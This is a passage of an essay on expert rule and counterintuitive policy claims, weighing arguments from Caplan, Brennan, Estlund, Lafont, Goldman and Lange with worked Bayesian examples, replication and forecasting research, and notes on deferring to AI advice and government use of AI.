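| Taxes are too high | 1.50 | 0.77 | 1.53 | 1.23 |
| Government regulates business too much | 1.23 | 0.97 | 1.13 | 1.08 |
| Education and job training are inadequate | 1.56 | 1.61 | 1.60 | 1.66 |

After the adjustments, being an economist still made a statistically significant difference on 31 of the 37 questions. The difference remained above one point on foreign aid, fell by more than half on taxes, and almost vanished on regulation. Ideology doesn't explain the gaps. *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, Caplan's 2006 essay for Cato Unbound, reports that the typical economist was a moderate Democrat and that adjusting for party and ideology made the overall gap slightly bigger.

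The method has two weaknesses. People choose whether to study economics, so some of the economists may have liked markets before they started, in ways that questions about party and ideology don't pick up. Caplan also has to treat the economists' answers as correct, which he defends only as a strong presumption because experts have been wrong before. On some subjects, the public's answers can be checked without that presumption. In another survey he cites, 41 percent of Americans put foreign aid among the two biggest areas of the federal budget, and only 14 percent put Social Security there, although Social Security is far larger.

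The direction of the errors matters to Caplan as much as their size. Most of the public's mistakes about trade, immigration and profits go in the same direction, so they don't cancel out. If some voters overestimated the benefits of immigration and others underestimated them equally, politicians could still win by following the facts. Caplan thinks the public makes these one-sided mistakes because a single vote almost never decides an election, so a voter can hold a comforting false belief without being personally worse off for it. He also finds that people mostly vote for what they think is good for society, not for themselves. This makes things worse in his view, because well-meaning people with false beliefs will support policies that benefit nobody.

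Caplan proposes ways to rely less on voters. Above all, he would leave more matters to private choice and markets. He also suggests letting the president's Council of Economic Advisers strike down laws as "uneconomical," and giving college graduates an extra vote. Since majorities are unlikely to agree to these changes, he encourages officials to depart from voters' wishes as far as they can without losing their jobs.

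The survey can't support all of this, because it compared people's beliefs and didn't test how well a council with a veto would govern. Caplan himself wrote in 2002 that the overall effect of mistaken beliefs on policy was uncertain and would take much more research to estimate. His evidence is a good reason to listen to economists about trade, but a much weaker reason to let them overturn laws.

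### A right not to be ruled by incompetent voters

The philosopher Jason Brennan reaches a similar conclusion in *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011) by asking what citizens owe each other. He starts with juries. If a jury ignores the evidence, relies on a conspiracy theory, or convicts a man because he is a Muslim, Brennan argues, the defendant has no duty to accept the verdict, even if it happens to be correct, because the jury reached it in an unacceptable way. Governments also make high-stakes decisions that people can't refuse. Brennan concludes that citizens have a right to competent decisions by competent people, and that electorates violate this right when they choose out of ignorance, wishful thinking or prejudice.

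As a remedy, he proposes requiring people to pass an exam on basic social science and the candidates before voting. He suggests trying it first in one small state, such as New Hampshire. He admits that a party in power could use the exam to exclude its opponents, and that nobody knows whether it would lead to better government.

Brennan says he is claiming only that incompetent people should not be in charge, not that experts should be. In Econlib's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, Caplan found this clearer and more convincing than his own version of the argument.

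Taking power from some people gives more of it to others. If an exam excludes 60 of 100 voters, each remaining voter's share of power rises from 1/100 to 1/40. The excluded 60 still have to obey the law, and they can reasonably ask why. Brennan would compare them to teenagers below the voting age. The age cutoff is also imperfect, but it reflects a real difference, and both teenagers and people who fail the exam can qualify later.

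This is a fair answer if everyone can trust the exam, but counterintuitive-policy claims make it hard to trust. An examiner who believed *Urban Dynamics* could ask whether low-cost housing helps the poor and mark "yes" as wrong. People who rejected the theory would then lose their votes, because the law would count their disagreement as evidence of incompetence. An exam limited to undisputed facts would avoid this problem, but it would miss most of the mistaken economic beliefs that worry Caplan.

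Brennan's principle also applies to experts. He imagines a doctor who asks a witch doctor what to prescribe. The witch doctor burns animal fat, throws in alphabet soup and reads off the name of a drug. Even if the drug is the right one, the doctor has wronged the patient by using such an unreliable method. Officials would likewise wrong a city's residents if they forced a housing policy on them because of a model whose recommendation reverses when an uncertain number changes slightly. Brewer and Hall found that this could happen with Forrester's model. *Democratic Legitimacy and the Competence Obligation*, a reply to Brennan, points out that an educated electorate can also decide badly, and argues for putting more of the burden on political parties. If parties offered only sound policies, voters would need to know much less to choose competently.

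### "What makes you boss?"

The philosopher David Estlund accepts much of what Caplan and Brennan believe about voters but rejects their conclusion. His argument, as Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, presents it, has three parts:

1. Some political decisions are better than others.
2. Some people know better than others which decisions those are.
3. It doesn't follow that those people may rule, because authority needs a justification that all qualified points of view could accept.

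Estlund calls the step from knowing better to having the right to rule the expert/boss fallacy. Even a skilled surgeon needs the patient's consent to operate. Most people never agreed to be governed, so political authority needs some other basis. In a 2006 post for Cato Unbound, Estlund considered the principle that whoever knows best may make and enforce the laws. On this principle, we could find out whether Catholics have a right to rule everyone else just by deciding whether Catholicism is true. He thinks this is plainly wrong, and that replacing Catholics with economists doesn't improve the argument.

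A "qualified" point of view can be mistaken, but it can't be crazy or vicious. Someone who thinks their race should rule other races has no standing to block a justification. But a reasonable person could suspect that economists or college graduates share some bias that no one has identified yet, and that it does more harm than their education does good. Caplan had adjusted for several obvious sources of bias. Estlund replied that people had often failed to notice such biases in the past, so it would be hasty to assume there were none left to find. He needed to show only that a reasonable person could worry about such a bias, and he didn't claim that economists had one.

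Estlund does care whether governments decide well. He points out that if only fairness mattered, we could replace elections with coin tosses. He thinks democracy has authority partly because it does better than chance, and because people with very different views can all see that it does. Like Brennan, he uses the example of a jury, but his jurors did their job, while Brennan's ignored the evidence. Even a properly run trial sometimes convicts an innocent person, and Estlund thinks the jailer still shouldn't free the prisoner on his own judgment. He and Brennan could both be right about juries and still disagree about which kind of juror voters resemble.

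This makes Estlund's view depend on facts about voters too. He accepts that a mostly selfish and uninformed electorate would lack the qualities that give it authority. But he doubts that quizzes can establish whether voters are like this, because parents also do badly on quizzes about raising children, and many of them may still make good decisions.

Caplan replied in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* that "because I know best" was a more satisfactory claim to power than "because there are more of us." He suspected Estlund of counting views as reasonable because they were popular. Caplan considered the average American's economic views "at least moderately crazy and vicious." If that disqualified those views, the public could not use them to object to rule by economists. He asked how wrong a majority would have to be before Estlund called it too unreasonable to be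 in charge.

The charge of circularity fails, because Estlund would disqualify a racist view even if most people held it. But he owes Caplan a standard for telling which views are qualified, and he hasn't supplied much of one. Estlund (2011) later conceded, in *Reply to Copp, Gaus, Richardson, and Edmundson*, that he had offered little positive argument for the acceptability requirement. He called it a "provisional leap," worth making to see whether a good theory could be built on it. Caplan's alternative is worse, because if disagreeing with economists about trade is enough to make a person unreasonable, economists get to decide who may object to them.

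*Authority and Expertise* (Viehoff 2016) cites Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen among the philosophers who doubt that Estlund's requirement rules out every form of epistocracy. Lippert-Rasmussen imagines a country where almost everyone is a Nazi. Estlund would disqualify their objections, so his requirement wouldn't stop a small decent minority from ruling them. Few people would mind that, but it means the requirement protects majority rule only where the majority is reasonable. Lippert-Rasmussen also notes that the whole electorate may have a hidden bias, just as graduates may, so a general worry about hidden biases is no reason to prefer equal votes to unequal ones.

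His own objection to expert rule is more practical. People may resist a policy that experts impose on them but cooperate with one they helped choose. Voters could therefore have better options than experts do, and even their second-best option could turn out better than the experts' best. For example, residents might fight a well-designed plan to clear old housing in court and defeat it, while a slightly worse plan of their own would go ahead. This gives experts a reason to share power even if they care only about results, but only where people would resist.

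### Recognizing an expert you have reason to doubt

Viehoff looks for an objection to epistocracy that doesn't depend on who counts as reasonable. He thinks that if expertise can give someone authority over me, it must be because obeying them makes up for my unreliability. So obeying has to help me, and it won't if I can't tell who the expert is.

Suppose a resident is right about housing policy 60 percent of the time, a real expert 90 percent, and a plausible fraud 30 percent. If the resident can't tell the expert from the fraud and tosses a coin to decide whom to obey, they will be right (90 + 30) / 2 = 60 percent of the time, the same as if they had relied on their own judgment. The expert's knowledge helps only if the resident can pick out the expert more often than chance.

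In many fields, people can easily identify experts by their results. Viehoff can tell whether shoes fit even though he can't make them. Political experts are harder to identify because political decisions require moral judgment, and he thinks people can assess someone's moral track record only by using their own moral views. Citizens with different views will therefore pick different experts, but a government needs most citizens to accept the same experts. Citizens could all follow some outward mark, such as a title, but people who want power will then acquire the mark without the knowledge. Those who obey without knowing why the mark matters also won't notice when it stops being a useful sign of expertise. A similar problem arose at Forrester's conferences, where his consistency impressed audiences who had no time to test his assumptions.

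Viehoff writes about experts in general. Counterintuitive-policy claims add a difficulty, because people who accept them have to trust an expert while distrusting the judgment they would use to choose one.

Forrester said that the human mind is not adapted to interpreting how social systems behave. But modelers work in a social system too. To decide which modeler to trust, citizens have to judge whether universities reward accuracy, whether funders influence results, and whether critics get a fair hearing. If people are bad at understanding social systems in general, they have little reason to trust their own choice of modeler. So the broader the claim about human intuition, the less it supports deferring to any particular expert.

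A narrower claim is easier to defend: people might be bad at predicting how housing will affect a city over thirty years but quite good at checking whether a modeler's past forecasts came true. They could then have good grounds for choosing an adviser even if they distrust their own intuition about cities, though how strongly they should believe that adviser is a separate question. This requires forecasts that people can check in time, which is a problem for policies that are expected to make things worse for the first five or ten years.

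Caplan's advice on persuasion makes the difficulty worse. He thinks people hold beliefs partly because the beliefs feel good, so he recommends wrapping a correct message in the right emotional packaging. He has found it fairly persuasive to tell students that people outside the classroom are wrong and that the students wouldn't want to be like them. This may well work, but it would work equally well for a mistaken teacher, so agreement won this way is no sign that the audience has recognized an expert. Jeffrey Friedman, who also took part in the *Cato Unbound* debate, thought voters who haven't learned economics are ignorant, not irrational. If he is right, experts have less excuse for emotional packaging, because they can try explaining their reasons first.

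### Who counts, and for how long?

Even a perfect forecast about low-cost housing would leave a city with choices that housing experts have no special ability to make.

One choice is whose lives to count. Suppose a city has 100 poor families, each with an income of $20,000. It builds cheap housing, and another 100 families move in. The move raises each of their incomes from $10,000 to $15,000. The average income of the city's poor falls from $20,000 to $17,500, although no family has lost income. Someone who looks only at the city's average will conclude that the housing made poverty worse.

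Forrester's theory describes a harder case, in which newcomers compete with existing residents for jobs and housing. The residents lose, but at least some of the newcomers presumably gain, or they wouldn't keep coming. A mayor who answers to the residents could oppose the housing and a member of Congress who answers to both groups could support it, based on the same forecast and without either making a factual mistake.

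The other choice is how far ahead to look. Suppose a housing program makes 500 families better off each year for ten years, then leaves 300 families worse off each year for the next thirty, because the buildings take up land that employers needed. If we count each family equally in each year, the program is ahead by 2,000 family-years after two decades (5,000 gained and 3,000 lost) and behind by 4,000 after four. Two people could agree on all these numbers and still disagree about whether the policy backfires, because one looks ahead twenty years and the other forty.

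Experts can settle such questions without noticing, by choosing what to add up. Caplan gives rent control as an example of a policy that may benefit a majority but cost society more than it gains. To conclude this, an economist would usually count a dollar lost by a landlord the same as a dollar gained by a tenant. A tenant who thinks the poor should count for more could accept all the economist's estimates and still support rent control. Some of the survey's questions may also have mixed factual and moral judgments. People who named high executive pay as a major reason for the economy's problems may have been mistaken about economics, or they may have meant that the pay was unfair.

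Disagreement about values doesn't excuse factual errors. If people support a housing program because they think it will reduce unemployment, and it won't, their own goals give them a reason to change their minds. Experts have the best claim to be followed on factual questions like this. Viehoff gives the example of a doctor on a plane who directs a passenger in saving someone's life. The doctor has to know how to do it, but needs no special insight into whether the life is worth saving. A city council could treat modelers the same way, by voting on whose welfare matters and over how many years, and then asking them which program does best by that standard. Their answer would deserve a lot of weight if they were good at forecasting.

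Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, argued that authority is legitimate when it helps people do what they already have reason to do. Stephen Darwall objected that a financial adviser may know exactly how you should save for retirement and still have no right to give you orders. Raz agreed that expertise alone isn't enough, but thought it could contribute to authority when combined with something else, such as a need for coordination.

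In *Legitimate Political Authority and Expertise*, Peter (2019) defends a version of Raz's view. Drivers already have a reason to keep to the same side of the road, but they can't act on it until someone tells them which side. An instruction that activates such a reason can bind them in a way that ordinary advice doesn't. Peter concludes that expertise can be a basis for political authority, and that a government that ignores good expertise may lose legitimacy.

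But she also thinks expertise soon reaches its limits in politics. Abortion, climate change and social services all involve facts and moral questions that are hard to get right. Where people have good grounds to dispute the experts' claims, authority has to come from procedures that citizens can hold each other to, such as elections or an arbitrator they have agreed on. By this standard, Forrester's model could not have given anyone authority over housing, because critics had good grounds to dispute its results. A model with a long record of accurate forecasts would be a stronger basis for authority, but only on the factual part of the question.

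### Following experts without handing over control

The political philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to asking citizens to defer "blindly." In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020), she calls deference blind when people have no reason to expect that the decision will match what they would choose themselves if they were well informed. A voter who picks a candidate by tossing a coin is deferring blindly, but people can lack technical knowledge without doing so. For example, a tenant who knows nothing about simulations might follow an economist because the economist shares her goals.

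On this definition, citizens who deferred to *Urban Dynamics* would mostly have done so blindly, because the book didn't discuss whose interests it put first. Even if a tenant had good reason to think the modelers were right about cities, she couldn't have inferred from that whether they cared about the same things she did.

Lafont also thinks that people can't make a conclusion their own without knowing the reasons for it. Someone who accepts on authority that cheap housing hurts the poor can obey that conclusion, but doesn't know what else to believe because of it. Forrester's explanation was that the housing attracts more poor people than the city can support. A citizen who has heard this explanation can ask whether it also counts against free clinics and good public schools, which attract people too, and may decide that the argument proves too much.

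Robert Goodin argues in *Between Full Endorsement and Blind Deference* that Lafont leaves out the middle ground, where people avoid blind deference by using their own judgment about when to defer, to whom, and how far. *Two Challenges for Participatory Deliberative Democracy* makes a related objection, that deferring to technical experts isn't blind because people can give reasons for it. Lafont replies to Goodin that good reasons to think someone is correct are not yet reasons to think their decisions will fit one's own values. The disagreement matters less when everyone wants the same thing. Nearly everybody wants a bridge that stays up, so a correct answer about the bridge is also the one they would choose. With housing policy, an adviser can be right about the effects and still recommend something that many people would reject even if they were fully informed.

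Elected officials might seem to solve the problem, since they can listen to experts, make the decision themselves, and lose their jobs if voters dislike the result. The experts' knowledge doesn't give them the power to decide, so Estlund's objection doesn't apply to them. Viehoff sees nothing wrong with choosing knowledgeable people for office, provided their authority comes from the office. Loren Lomasky, another participant in the *Cato Unbound* debate, thought it was enough that voters can "throw the rascals out," since they choose between candidates rather than policies.

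That is a good answer when officials make the decision, but sometimes they don't. *The expertocratic shortcut*, a critique of Lafont, warns about experts who expect politicians to defer blindly and accept the agenda they set. If officials can't question the advice and feel unable to refuse it, the experts are in effect deciding, and voters don't affect them by replacing the officials. The philosopher John Danaher has raised a similar worry about rule by algorithm. Lafont adds that being able to withdraw consent later isn't enough for self-government. Citizens who hand all decisions to a dictator don't live in a democracy just because they can change their minds later.

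Elections are also a weak check on policies that are supposed to make things worse at first. Voters may throw out an official who was right, or accept a plausible excuse and keep one who was wrong. They are not very good at judging officials even in easier cases. Brennan cites research that found they punish incumbents for bad weather.

Elections can still protect people who believe a forecast but don't want to be harmed by the policy. Residents who would lose their homes to a clearance program can vote against it even if it would help the city in thirty years. To do that, they need to know what officials are doing and why. Caplan's suggestion that officials use their political slack is therefore still open to the objection. He recommends using it for decisions that voters would oppose, and this works only to the extent that voters can't or won't remove the officials responsible.

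## How much should a surprising policy claim persuade someone who cannot check it?

Most voters who hear a surprising forecast will never run the model behind it. They can still estimate how much the forecast should change their beliefs by using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence.

Suppose a modeler announces that ending a housing program would help poor residents. A citizen finds this unlikely and gives it a 10 percent chance of being true. The citizen also needs two numbers about the model: how often its result is "helps" when ending a program really would help, and how often its result is "helps" when ending the program wouldn't. Say these are 0.8 and 0.3. Then:

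new belief = (0.10 × 0.8) / (0.10 × 0.8 + 0.90 × 0.3) = 0.08 / 0.35 ≈ 23 percent

Suppose that ten of 100 claims like this one are true, and that the model's result is "helps" for eight of those ten. The result is also "helps" for 27 of the 90 false claims, so only eight of the 35 "helps" results, or 23 percent, are correct. A "helps" result therefore raises the chance that the claim is true from 10 percent to 23 percent, but the claim is still probably false. That gives the citizen a decent reason to want a trial somewhere, but not a good reason to close the program.

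Now suppose the modeler starts with a lecture on how badly people understand cities, which convinces the citizen that intuition is worthless here. The citizen then starts from 50 percent instead of 10, and the same model result leads to a belief of about 73 percent. The lecture contained no information about housing, yet it multiplied the citizen's odds by nine (from 1:9 to 1:1), while the model result multiplied them by only 2.7.

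A claim that affects the conclusion this much needs its own evidence, and Forrester's main evidence was a story about one class of students. Even if the lecture is right, the 50 percent doesn't follow from it. If intuition is worthless, the citizen should ignore it and look for another starting point, such as how often ending a social program has helped the people it served. If the answer is one time in ten, someone with no intuitions should start at 10 percent. Someone who thinks the lecture has a 30 percent chance of being right, and who would start at 50 percent if it were, should start at 22 percent and end up at 43 percent.

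The model's error rates may also be worse than they look, because modelers choose which results to announce. Suppose they run the model twice, with different but equally plausible settings, and publish whichever result is surprising. If the runs are independent, the chance of a false "helps" rises from 0.3 to 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.5. A citizen who starts at 10 percent should then end up at only 15 percent. Choosing between runs also raises the chance of a true "helps" above 0.8, but even if it rose to 1, the citizen would reach only 18 percent.

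### When disagreement counts as proof

The argument becomes self-sealing if the modeler also treats residents' objection to closing the program as proof of how badly people understand cities.

Residents' objection supports the modeler only if they are more likely to object when the modeler is right than when the modeler is wrong. If nine in ten would object either way, their objection should not change the citizen's belief. If they are more likely to object when the modeler is right, their agreement must count against the modeler, so objection and agreement cannot both be support. A citizen who knows that their belief will rise to 30 percent whatever the residents say should already hold it at 30 percent before asking them.

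Still, people do make systematic mistakes, and it has to be possible to say so. A legitimate theory of why people go wrong predicts something that could turn out false, beyond the fact that people will disagree with its author. Forrester thought people learn about cause and effect from simple systems, where the cause is close to the symptom. If so, they should predict well when effects come quickly and worse as delays lengthen, including on problems whose answers are already known. A psychologist could test this without deciding who is right about housing. Caplan partly tested his own theory when he adjusted his survey for income and ideology, since the gaps could have disappeared.

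Alfeld's complaint in the dispute over *Urban Dynamics* that the members of HUD's committee had not studied system dynamics is a borderline case. As an explanation of why critics are wrong, it predicts that people who do study the method will tend to accept the results. James Hester came from MIT's own urban laboratory and still rejected Forrester's specific policy conclusions, which is weak evidence against that explanation. If someone replied that Hester couldn't have really understood the method, they would be making the explanation impossible to refute.

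People can dismiss expert agreement in the same way. The philosopher Neil Levy points out in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) that people who reject mainstream climate science regularly attribute the consensus to "groupthink." Groupthink does happen and would be a good reason to discount a consensus, but the critics need evidence that the scientists would have agreed even if their data had been different, and the consensus itself is not such evidence.

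### Is surprise a warning sign?

The citizen began at 10 percent because the claim seemed implausible. Psychologists have repeated many published experiments to see which results hold up, and their work provides some evidence on whether that impression deserves weight.

The largest early replication effort was *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015). Its 270 contributors repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals, using the original materials where they could. Of the 97 results that were originally statistically significant, 35 were significant again in the same direction. The researchers would have expected about 89 if all the original effects had been real and accurately measured.

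Surprising findings replicated less often. The rank correlation between how surprising a finding was and whether it replicated was a modest −0.24, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. The strength of the original statistical evidence predicted replication somewhat better. The original team's experience and expertise made almost no difference.

Surprising findings might fail more often for at least two reasons. Journal editors like novelty, so they may publish a surprising result on weaker evidence. Even when the evidence is equally strong, improbable claims are more often false, as in the housing example. The second reason applies only if people's sense of what is improbable is somewhat accurate.

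For *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020) gave 233 people without a psychology PhD short descriptions of 27 well-known findings and asked which would replicate. Participants were right 59 percent of the time, or 67 percent if they were also told how strong the original evidence was. Always answering "yes" would have scored 52 percent, since 14 of the 27 had replicated.

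The group did much better when most of its members agreed. In a synopsis of the preprint, *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social Science Studies Replicate* (2019), the same researchers report that nine of the ten findings people trusted most had replicated, but none of the four they trusted least did. The numbers are small, but they suggest that widespread disbelief is worth taking seriously.

One person's hunch is much weaker evidence. If someone starts at 50 percent and has a hunch that the claim is false, and such hunches are right 59 percent of the time for true and false claims alike, their belief should fall only to 41 percent. The model's "helps" result would then raise it to 65 percent. So a citizen who starts at 10 percent needs more than a feeling of surprise to justify that starting point, such as evidence that claims of this kind are rarely true or strong agreement among people who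 know the city well.

Experts aren't reliably better forecasters. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analyzed 53,298 forecasts about 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. The average forecast was quite informative, though forecasters tended to expect larger effects than researchers found. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the relevant field didn't help, and more confident people were less accurate. In *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022), 90 practitioners from behavioral science companies predicted how well 53 "nudges" would get gym members to exercise more. They did no better than a simple rule that predicted no effect for any nudge.

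Language models have produced impressive forecasts too, though not on every kind of task. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. Its predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, and it matched or beat human forecasters. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) summarizes a program in which two groups of people predicted which findings would replicate with 76 and 78 percent accuracy, by the best measure for each group. None of the program's three automated methods worked consistently, but they weren't general-purpose language models forecasting the size of an effect.

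*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) tests forecasts that are closer to policy. Vivalt gave language models the plans that researchers had registered for their studies, nearly all of them randomized trials, and asked for forecasts of results that came out after the models' knowledge cutoffs. She measured effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's outcomes vary. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, forecast 862 results from 21 papers with an average squared error of 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. The models also gave ranges meant to contain the result 80 percent of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges did so about that often, and wider ranges went with larger errors.

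These forecasts are good enough to help a city that has not run its own trial. They are weaker evidence about counterintuitive claims, because relatively few of the effects in Vivalt's sample were harmful and the models seldom predicted harm. A forecaster can do well on such a sample without being good at spotting the occasional policy that backfires.

### From experiments to policy

The lesson about selective reporting applies to policy as well as psychology. Modelers, journals and politicians all have reasons to publicize surprising results, and a simulation with many uncertain settings gives whoever runs it many chances to find one.

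Studies outside psychology also fail to replicate. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports new tests of 274 claims from across those fields, of which 55 percent held up. In the same program, at least five analysts re-examined the data behind each of 100 papers. According to the Center for Open Science, 74 percent of the reanalyses led to the original conclusion, 24 percent to no effect or no clear answer, and only 2 percent to the opposite effect. So if the claim that ending a housing program helps the poor turns out to be wrong, we can't assume that ending it hurts them, because it may make little difference.

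It's less clear that ordinary people's skill at spotting doubtful findings carries over to policy claims. The lay participants judged claims about how individuals behave, such as whether comparing yourself with someone popular makes you feel worse. Everyone has a lifetime of experience with such questions, but nobody has watched dozens of cities end housing programs and followed the residents for thirty years. Forrester could accept all of Hoogeveen's results, because he thought people understood their own surroundings well but misjudged the system as a whole. Most people can also share the same mistake about the economy, as Caplan's survey illustrates.

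A citizen should therefore give some kinds of surprise more weight than others. Residents' disbelief is informative when a model implies that poor families will move to a neighborhood where they know nobody, but much less so when it predicts the city's unemployment rate three decades later.

Experiments also tend to measure a fairly direct response, while counterintuitive policy claims usually depend on what happens after people respond to each other. Language models have trouble simulating those interactions. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) describes groups of simulated people playing a public-goods game, where each player decides how much to put into a shared pot. First-round contributions were close to those of real people for eight of 11 models. But real players contribute less as the game goes on, and the simulated ones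 didn't. Letting players pay to punish each other raises contributions in human groups, but it lowered contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison.

A city council that relied on one of those four models would have received a counterintuitive and incorrect warning against punishing free riders. The council could not have detected the error from the models' realistic opening moves.

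### Choosing between experts

A citizen who can't judge the claim may be able to judge the people making it. The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. In *Experts* (2001), he lists five sources of evidence:

- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's
- agreement from other experts
- assessments of the experts by other experts, including credentials
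- evidence of the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

Arguments are hard for novices to use because they often depend on what Goldman calls esoteric statements, which only specialists can judge. Novices can still notice whether each side answers the other's points. Goldman treats answering them as a sign of expertise, but one to use cautiously, since a practiced debater can look better informed than they are. Levy is more pessimistic, and expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts unless the experts are skilled debaters too.

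Agreement among experts helps only if they are at least partly independent. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Once we know the guru's opinion, a thousand followers add nothing, because they would have agreed with him whether he was right or wrong. In the housing example, one model raised the citizen's belief from 10 to 23 percent. A second model with the same error rates would raise it to 44 percent if its errors were independent of the first model's. If its team copied the first team's assumptions, the citizen's belief should stay at 23 percent. The same caution applies to two AI systems trained on much of the same text.

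Credentials show that other experts accept someone's training, but forecasting evidence gives a reason not to rely on credentials too heavily. DellaVigna and Vivalt found that field expertise didn't make people better at predicting results. A professor of housing policy may know far more than a citizen about existing research and still be no better at predicting the next study's results.

Interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may choose more promising drugs to study, so the difference doesn't prove that anyone lied. But a citizen would still have been right to ask who paid for the Palm Coast model, which a developer wanted to use to convince officials that its homes would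 become affordable.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. In 2001, an ordinary person couldn't tell whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. If an astronomer keeps getting such predictions right, people who know no astronomy can conclude that the astronomer knows something they don't.

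Housing forecasts can also be checked eventually, but a thirty-year forecast can't be checked in time to help someone voting this year. Citizens can instead ask for the modeler's older forecasts, or for shorter-term predictions from the same model. Forrester's world model would not do well on this test, because its basic run predicted that population growth would stop by 2020. A modeler's record on other subjects is less useful, since someone can be good at predicting rents and bad at predicting where people will move.

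Levy agrees that all five kinds of evidence are relevant but denies that novices can use them to settle a real dispute. For example, scientists constantly rely on each other's work, and it takes knowledge of the field to tell healthy reliance from herding. He thinks people mostly use Goldman's criteria to extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones, so someone who starts with bad sources will apply the criteria and reach bad conclusions.

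This is a serious problem for judging arguments and consensus. It seems less serious for judging track records, at least when a forecaster publishes specific predictions in advance and someone else scores all of them. The citizen still has to trust the scorer, but counting correct forecasts takes much less expertise than judging a model of a city.

### Replacing your own judgment or adding to it

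Philosophers disagree about what should happen to the citizen's own reasons once the citizen finds an adviser with an excellent record. Some think the adviser's judgment should replace those reasons, while others think it should be added to them, so that the citizen believes whatever the total evidence supports. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) applies this dispute to AI systems, calling the first view "AI Preemptionism" and arguing for a version of the second.

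The best argument for replacing your own opinion with that of an expert or AI system is that mixing the two can make you less accurate. Suppose an AI system answers 90 percent of yes-or-no questions about housing correctly, a resident answers 60 percent correctly, and their mistakes are independent. In 100 questions they will disagree on about 42, and the AI will be right on about 36 of those. If the resident overrules the AI in a random half of these disagreements, the resident will end up with about 75 correct answers instead of 90.

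A resident who weighs the total evidence properly wouldn't overrule the AI on a whim. When the two disagree, the AI is right 36 times out of 42, so the resident should follow it with 86 percent confidence instead of 90. For one person, both views recommend the same answer, with slightly different confidence.

The difference becomes much larger when many people disagree with the AI. Suppose neither answer was more likely at the start, and six residents, each right 60 percent of the time, independently reach the opposite conclusion. The chance that the AI is right then falls to about 44 percent, even though it is far more reliable than any one resident. If each resident had simply deferred to the AI, nobody would have found this out. As with experts, the residents have to be reasonably independent, so six people repeating the same rumor would count as one.

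Lange's objections to replacement are mostly about what users stop noticing. An AI system may have missed something a user knows, but its good record leads the user to assume it has taken everything into account. It may also give no reasons that the user can follow. A doctor who drops their own reasoning in favor of an unexplained diagnosis has no basis for noticing a mistake. Human experts cause similar problems, but Lange thinks their hesitations and contradictions are easier to notice than an AI system's. The objection is weaker for systems that can explain their answers at length, although an explanation helps only if it reflects what produced the answer.

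His alternative is to defer to a system with a proven record unless at least one of four conditions holds:

- the question is outside the area where people have validated the system
- there is evidence of bias or repeated errors
- a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees
- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider

Lange presents this as a total-evidence view, but it works more like replacement with exceptions. If none of the conditions holds, the user defers, and a weak doubt has no effect. The six residents could each follow the rule and never learn that they all had the same doubt. A city that wanted to use their judgment would have to collect it before showing them the AI's answer.

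Even so, Lange thinks few current AI systems meet the requirements for this kind of authority, which include sustained accuracy in the system's field and some way for users to detect its failures. Some medical imaging systems come close, because they have a narrow task and clinicians can question unusual results. A model that forecasts the effects of ending a housing program would have trouble meeting the accuracy requirement, because few cities have ended one and measured the effects for long enough to validate the model.

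The fourth condition gives citizens the most to do, and a sweeping claim that human intuition is unreliable would remove it. For example, the resident may think families come to the neighborhood to be near relatives, and suspect that the model ignores this. Under Lange's rule, that suspicion is enough to withhold deference for now, even without proof that the model is wrong. The modeler can answer it by showing where the model accounts for relatives, but not by dismissing intuition in general.

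## Do officials and citizens follow AI advice on policy when it contradicts their own judgment?

Lange's rule is hard to follow because users have to notice a reason for doubt and then act on it. In experiments, people sometimes follow advice they should have rejected and sometimes reject advice that was right. Little of this research is about public policy, and governments seem to use AI mostly for more modest tasks than recommending policies.

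### What governments use AI for

An AI system can summarize evidence, draft documents, forecast a policy's effects, or recommend a policy. Drafting is the best documented of these uses. In *Ministry of Defence*, a written answer to the UK Parliament, Luke Pollard (2026) said that defense officials may use approved language models to help draft policy and legislation, but remain responsible for approving the result. *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, November 2026) reports, based on a freedom-of-information request, that the ministry keeps no central record of which policy documents AI helped to write and leaves individual staff to verify what the AI produces.

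Ireland has stricter rules for some tasks. Its government published *Guidelines for the Responsible Use of AI in the Public Service* in May 2025. Staff may use AI to draft official reports, according to The Journal's *AI can be used to create drafts of government reports*, but they may not use it to generate answers to questions from members of parliament or journalists (Hosford, 2026, *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs*). Britain's defense ministry lets officials use AI when they develop answers to parliamentary questions, according to Pollard's (2025) answer, *Ministry of Defence*.

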